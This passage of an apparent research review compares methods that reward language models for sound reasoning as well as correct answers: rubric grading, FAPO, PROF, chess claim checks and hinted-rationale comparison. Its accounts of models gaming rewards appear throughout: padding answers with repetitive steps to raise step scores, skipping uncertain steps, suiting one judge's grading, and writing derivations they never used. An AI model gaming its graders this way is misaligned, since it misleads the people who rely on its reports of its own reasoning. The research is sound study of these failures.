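Wang and colleagues trained models to judge pairs of responses, using a reward that multiplies a score for the choice (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) by a score for the reasons. The second score depends on how many of the human experts' reasons the model found and how high it listed them. For each matching reason, the program calculates the share of the model's reasons, up to and including that one, that match. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If the experts gave four reasons and the model chose correctly, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42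 when its first and third reasons match, and (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16 when its fourth and fifth do.

Rationale consistency, the agreement with the experts' reasons, rose from 25% before training to 37%, whereas outcome-only training had lowered it. The share of reasons citing specific evidence reached 98.7%. The choices also improved, with the 14-billion-parameter model averaging 82.9% over two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% after outcome-only training. The team then used two larger judge models, one trained with the combined reward and one with the outcome-only reward, to supply the reward for another model. On creative writing, that model scored 69% when it learned from the combined-reward judge and 62% when it learned from the outcome-only judge.

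The answer still has to count. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge model made choices that contradicted them.

This experiment is less open than Yu and colleagues' to the objection that the same judge gave the reward and measured the result. One model compared the reasons with lists based on human explanations during training, and another, DeepSeek-R1, did so in the evaluation. However, the large gain was on the same human preference dataset that supplied the training data. On creative writing, where different people wrote the reasons, consistency rose by only 1.4 points, so the model may have partly learned what one group of annotators tends to mention. The method also needs human explanations for every training example, which most maths datasets lack.

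### Grading against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a grade for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubric had to accept any valid method and require explicit links between steps, so that a miracle step would lose points. Gemini then graded sample solutions, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the Rubric Reward Model, to predict those grades. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, using the Rubric Reward Model's grade divided by ten as the reward.

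The rubric helped a small model detect flawed positives. The Rubric Reward Model had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a similar-sized model that had only descriptions of the six kinds of flaw, and 0.38 for a process reward model. But 17.6% of responses with full marks were still flawed.

The main result uses Verified Pass@K, which works like CoT-Pass@K with Gemini as the judge. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model trained on answers scored 26.7% and the one trained on rubrics scored 62.6%, a difference of about 11 of the 30 problems. Miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113.

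Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer derivations, which leave more room for slips. In the problem about undoing a geometric transformation six times, the rubric-trained model proved that applying the transformation twice returns every point to its starting position, but then got one coordinate wrong while checking its answer. The model trained on answers had reached the same answer by miscounting the steps, which is a much worse flaw.

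Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the grades for training the reward model and judged the final results. If the trained model had learned to suit Gemini's grading in particular, Gemini's scores for it would be too high. The counts below come from human labels, which the team collected for a sample of correct answers from both models.

| | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the sample | 403 | 457 |
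| Sound, according to people | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, according to people | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Flawed, according to Gemini | 185 (46%) | 204 (45%) |

Gemini caught 95% of the flawed rationales from the first model and 99% of those from the second, so it had not become more lenient. But the improvement is much smaller than it looks from the headline figures. The rubric-trained model wrote a larger number of sound solutions but about the same number of flawed ones, and the fall from 38% to 33% could be due to chance.

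Part of the explanation is that the count of miracle steps excludes responses to which Gemini gave full marks. The team left these out on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have corrected them. But the reward reinforces flawed responses most strongly when they get full marks, so excluding them makes the method look better than it is. The kinds of flaw may also have changed without changing the number of flawed responses, since a harmless slip and a miracle step each count as one.

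Writing one rubric per problem takes fairly little compute, whereas Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem. But writing the rubrics requires a model that can already solve the training problems, and the team removed problems where Gemini's answer differed from the stored answer.

### A smaller reward for flawed positives

Ding and colleagues' method, FAPO, keeps the answer check and changes the reward only for flawed positives, which are right answers with unsound rationales. These earn 0 by default, while right answers with sound rationales earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

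In the 16/64 group from the first section, one response was sound, one struck out the sixes and six had wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.70. The sound response gets an advantage of +2.33 and the flawed one gets +0.90, whereas both got +1.73 under the answer check. Training still reinforces the false cancellation, but less strongly.

Now suppose the model has improved, and five responses are sound, one is flawed and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.375 and the flawed response's advantage is −0.44. With the default reward, a flawed response's advantage turns negative once sound responses outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues chose this default because they believe shortcuts help a model find right answers early in training but hold it back later.

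Their own tests suggest that the penalty should start sooner than it does by default. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the performance score was 32.1 without a penalty, 36.8 with the default, and 39.6 when the penalty started once there was one sound solution for every two wrong answers.

The rule could also help with memorized answers. If all eight answers are right but only one rationale is sound, the answer check gives every response an advantage of zero. FAPO gives the sound one +2.65 and each flawed one −0.38, so the model can keep learning from a question it always answers correctly. If none of the rationales is sound, the rewards are equal again and the question has no effect on training.

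Finding flawed positives during training requires a fast detector. The team trained one with 4 billion parameters on labels from Qwen3-32B. They lowered its reward when it placed the first error far from the labelled step, because it could otherwise guess that a solution was flawed without locating the error. The detector added less than 20% to the training time.

A more detailed reward, based on the share of steps before the first error, worked less well. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, which left more gaps in the reasoning.

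The table compares models with 32 billion parameters after outcome-only training and after FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, outcome-only | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, FAPO | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Flawed right answers (Qwen3-32B), outcome-only | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Flawed right answers (Qwen3-32B), FAPO | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |
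| Flawed right answers (people), outcome-only | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Flawed right answers (people), FAPO | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Qwen3-32B labelled the detector's training data and also judged the results, so its percentages may be too favourable. The human counts also show an improvement, falling from 15 to 9 of 60 responses, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The gain in soundness was smallest on multiple-choice questions, where flawed positives were most common. The training problems were all mathematical, which may be part of the reason.

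### Leaving out doubtful responses

A rationale score can influence training without being part of the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it only to choose which responses the model learns from. In one setting, the paper's method, PROF, samples 16 responses to a question and keeps eight, balancing right and wrong answers as evenly as possible. A process reward model scores the steps in each response. Among responses with right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest average scores. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps either the lowest-scoring ones or a random selection. The reward then depends only on the final answer.

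In the 16/64 example, PROF would ideally drop the response that strikes out the sixes. The version of PROF that keeps the lowest-scoring wrong answers would also tend to drop the response that reasons well and then miscopies the result, so training would not make its good steps less likely.

Ye and colleagues tested the filter on responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Claude judged that 26.28% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, but dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. By these figures, the filter lowers the flawed share from 26% to about 18% but also discards about 44% of the sound responses.

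The team chose filtering because adding the step scores to the reward had failed. Under that reward, the model wrote increasingly long responses with repetitive steps, which raised the average step score. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for ordinary GRPO and 51.7% for the better version of PROF. With PROF, padding a wrong answer with high-scoring steps doesn't increase its reward. A response with high step scores is still more likely to stay in the training set, so the pressure to inflate those scores is weaker but remains.

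Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 6% of the right answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with GRPO. The scorer and the auditor came from different developers, so a shared preference is less likely than in the studies that used one model for both. But the difference is small, and no human graders checked it. Both figures are far below the 26% found before training, so ordinary GRPO may have removed most of the flaws by itself. How much it removed is unclear, because the audits before and after training used different questions.

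PROF has to generate and score responses that it then discards, but it saves time by training on fewer responses. With the same estimated amount of compute, its accuracy was almost 2 points higher than GRPO's.

### Checking claims with a program

A program can replace the judge if the rationale makes claims with known answers. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this in chess, where an engine can evaluate any position. They call the method verifiable process supervision.

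They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 positions with rationales built from the engine's analysis. Each rationale considers three moves in a fixed format, with claims about captures, checks, the likely continuation and the chance of winning. The format lets a program find every claim without having to interpret free text. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

reward = format + move quality + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ

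Here rₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, wₖ is its weight, and λ sets how much the claims count overall. The weights shift towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong. For example, if the model averages 0.95 on captures and 0.35 on continuations, continuations get more weight. Shifting the weights helped only modestly after the short fine-tuning described here, but more after fine-tuning on a million positions.

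In the table, win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's. Consistency is the share of positions where the model plays the move it gave the highest chance.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Then outcome-only training | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
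| Or training with claim checks | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Then outcome-only training | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Or training with claim checks | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Outcome-only training made both models' claims much worse, even though they had already learned from thousands of accurate rationales. The Llama model's error of 0.732 is worse than always writing 50%, which can never be off by more than 0.5. Yu and colleagues' puzzle results might suggest that good examples are enough to protect a rationale. The results may differ because a good chess move earned its reward whatever the model wrote about its chances, whereas the puzzle models may have needed their steps to reach the answer.

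The results were similar on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was almost the same with claim checks (76.3%) as with fine-tuning followed by outcome-only training (76.0%). But claim checks raised the share of correct arithmetic claims from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the rationale's conclusion from 62.1% to 88.9%.

Fluent writing can't affect a program's verdict, which is the method's great advantage. However, Kim and colleagues mostly measured the same claims they had rewarded. They also had three judge models rate chess rationales from 1 to 5, and at matched accuracy Qwen3-8B averaged 3.42 with the new method and 2.58 with outcome-only training. The outcome-only model in that comparison had not learned the fixed format, so the ratings may partly reflect the format.

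Correct claims don't necessarily make a valid argument. The statement 16/64 = 1/4 is true, so an arithmetic check would accept it even if the model had reached it by striking out the sixes. Many of the invalid rationales that Puduppully and colleagues found had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity. A checker has to determine which quantity each step needs, which is harder in most subjects than checking a capture in chess.

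### Beating a rationale written from the answer

Lin and colleagues designed their remedy for training questions that the model has already seen. During training, a judge compares the model's ordinary rationales with hinted ones, which the model wrote to fit a given answer. The model earns a reward when its ordinary rationales are better than the hinted ones.

Comparing the model's rationale with a hinted one addresses the main weakness of the answer check, which is that a model can pass it by recalling the answer. The hinted rationale already comes with the right answer, so recall gives the model no advantage. Choosing the better of two rationales may also be easier for a judge than grading one.

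But the hinted rationales are a low standard, because a rationale can beat a bad one and still be wrong, as the mistake about pertussis toxin in Lin and colleagues' example shows. If the model's rationales come to beat the hinted ones every time, they will all earn the same reward and GRPO will have nothing left to reinforce. The hinted rationales would then need replacing with better ones.

The judge might also learn to recognize the style of a hinted rationale instead of its flaws, and the model could then win comparisons by avoiding that style. Doctors' ratings of the trained model's rationales would be a better test of the method than Gemini's. The method also adds computation to training, because the model must write the hinted rationales and the judge must read rationales in pairs.

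### Risks of rewarding the rationale

Even a mediocre judge can help a great deal when the model has memorized the answer. In the earlier example, the chance of a right answer was 0.90 after a correct rationale and 0.95 after an incorrect one, so the answer check slightly favoured incorrect rationales. Suppose that a response now earns a reward only if its answer is right and a judge passes its rationale. If the judge passes 90% of sound rationales and catches 70% of flawed ones, whatever the answer, the chances of a reward become

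correct rationale: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

incorrect rationale: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285

Training would now strongly favour correct rationales. But any model rewarded by a judge can learn to earn higher ratings without reasoning better. Training reinforces the flawed rationales that the judge accepts, so over time the judge may catch a smaller share of flawed rationales. In this example, the reward would stop favouring sound rationales if that share fell from 70% to about 15%. The judge's ratings would rise meanwhile, so a developer would need new human ratings, or at least a judge not used in training, to notice the problem.

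Rewarding the text can also make it look better without making it a more accurate record of how the model reached its answer. A model that has memorized an answer could learn to write a valid derivation that it never used. The derivation would be more useful to a student, but it could mislead someone studying how the model works more than an obviously empty rationale would. Yu and colleagues also warn that more detailed rationales may lead people to rely too much on reasoning that is persuasive but wrong.
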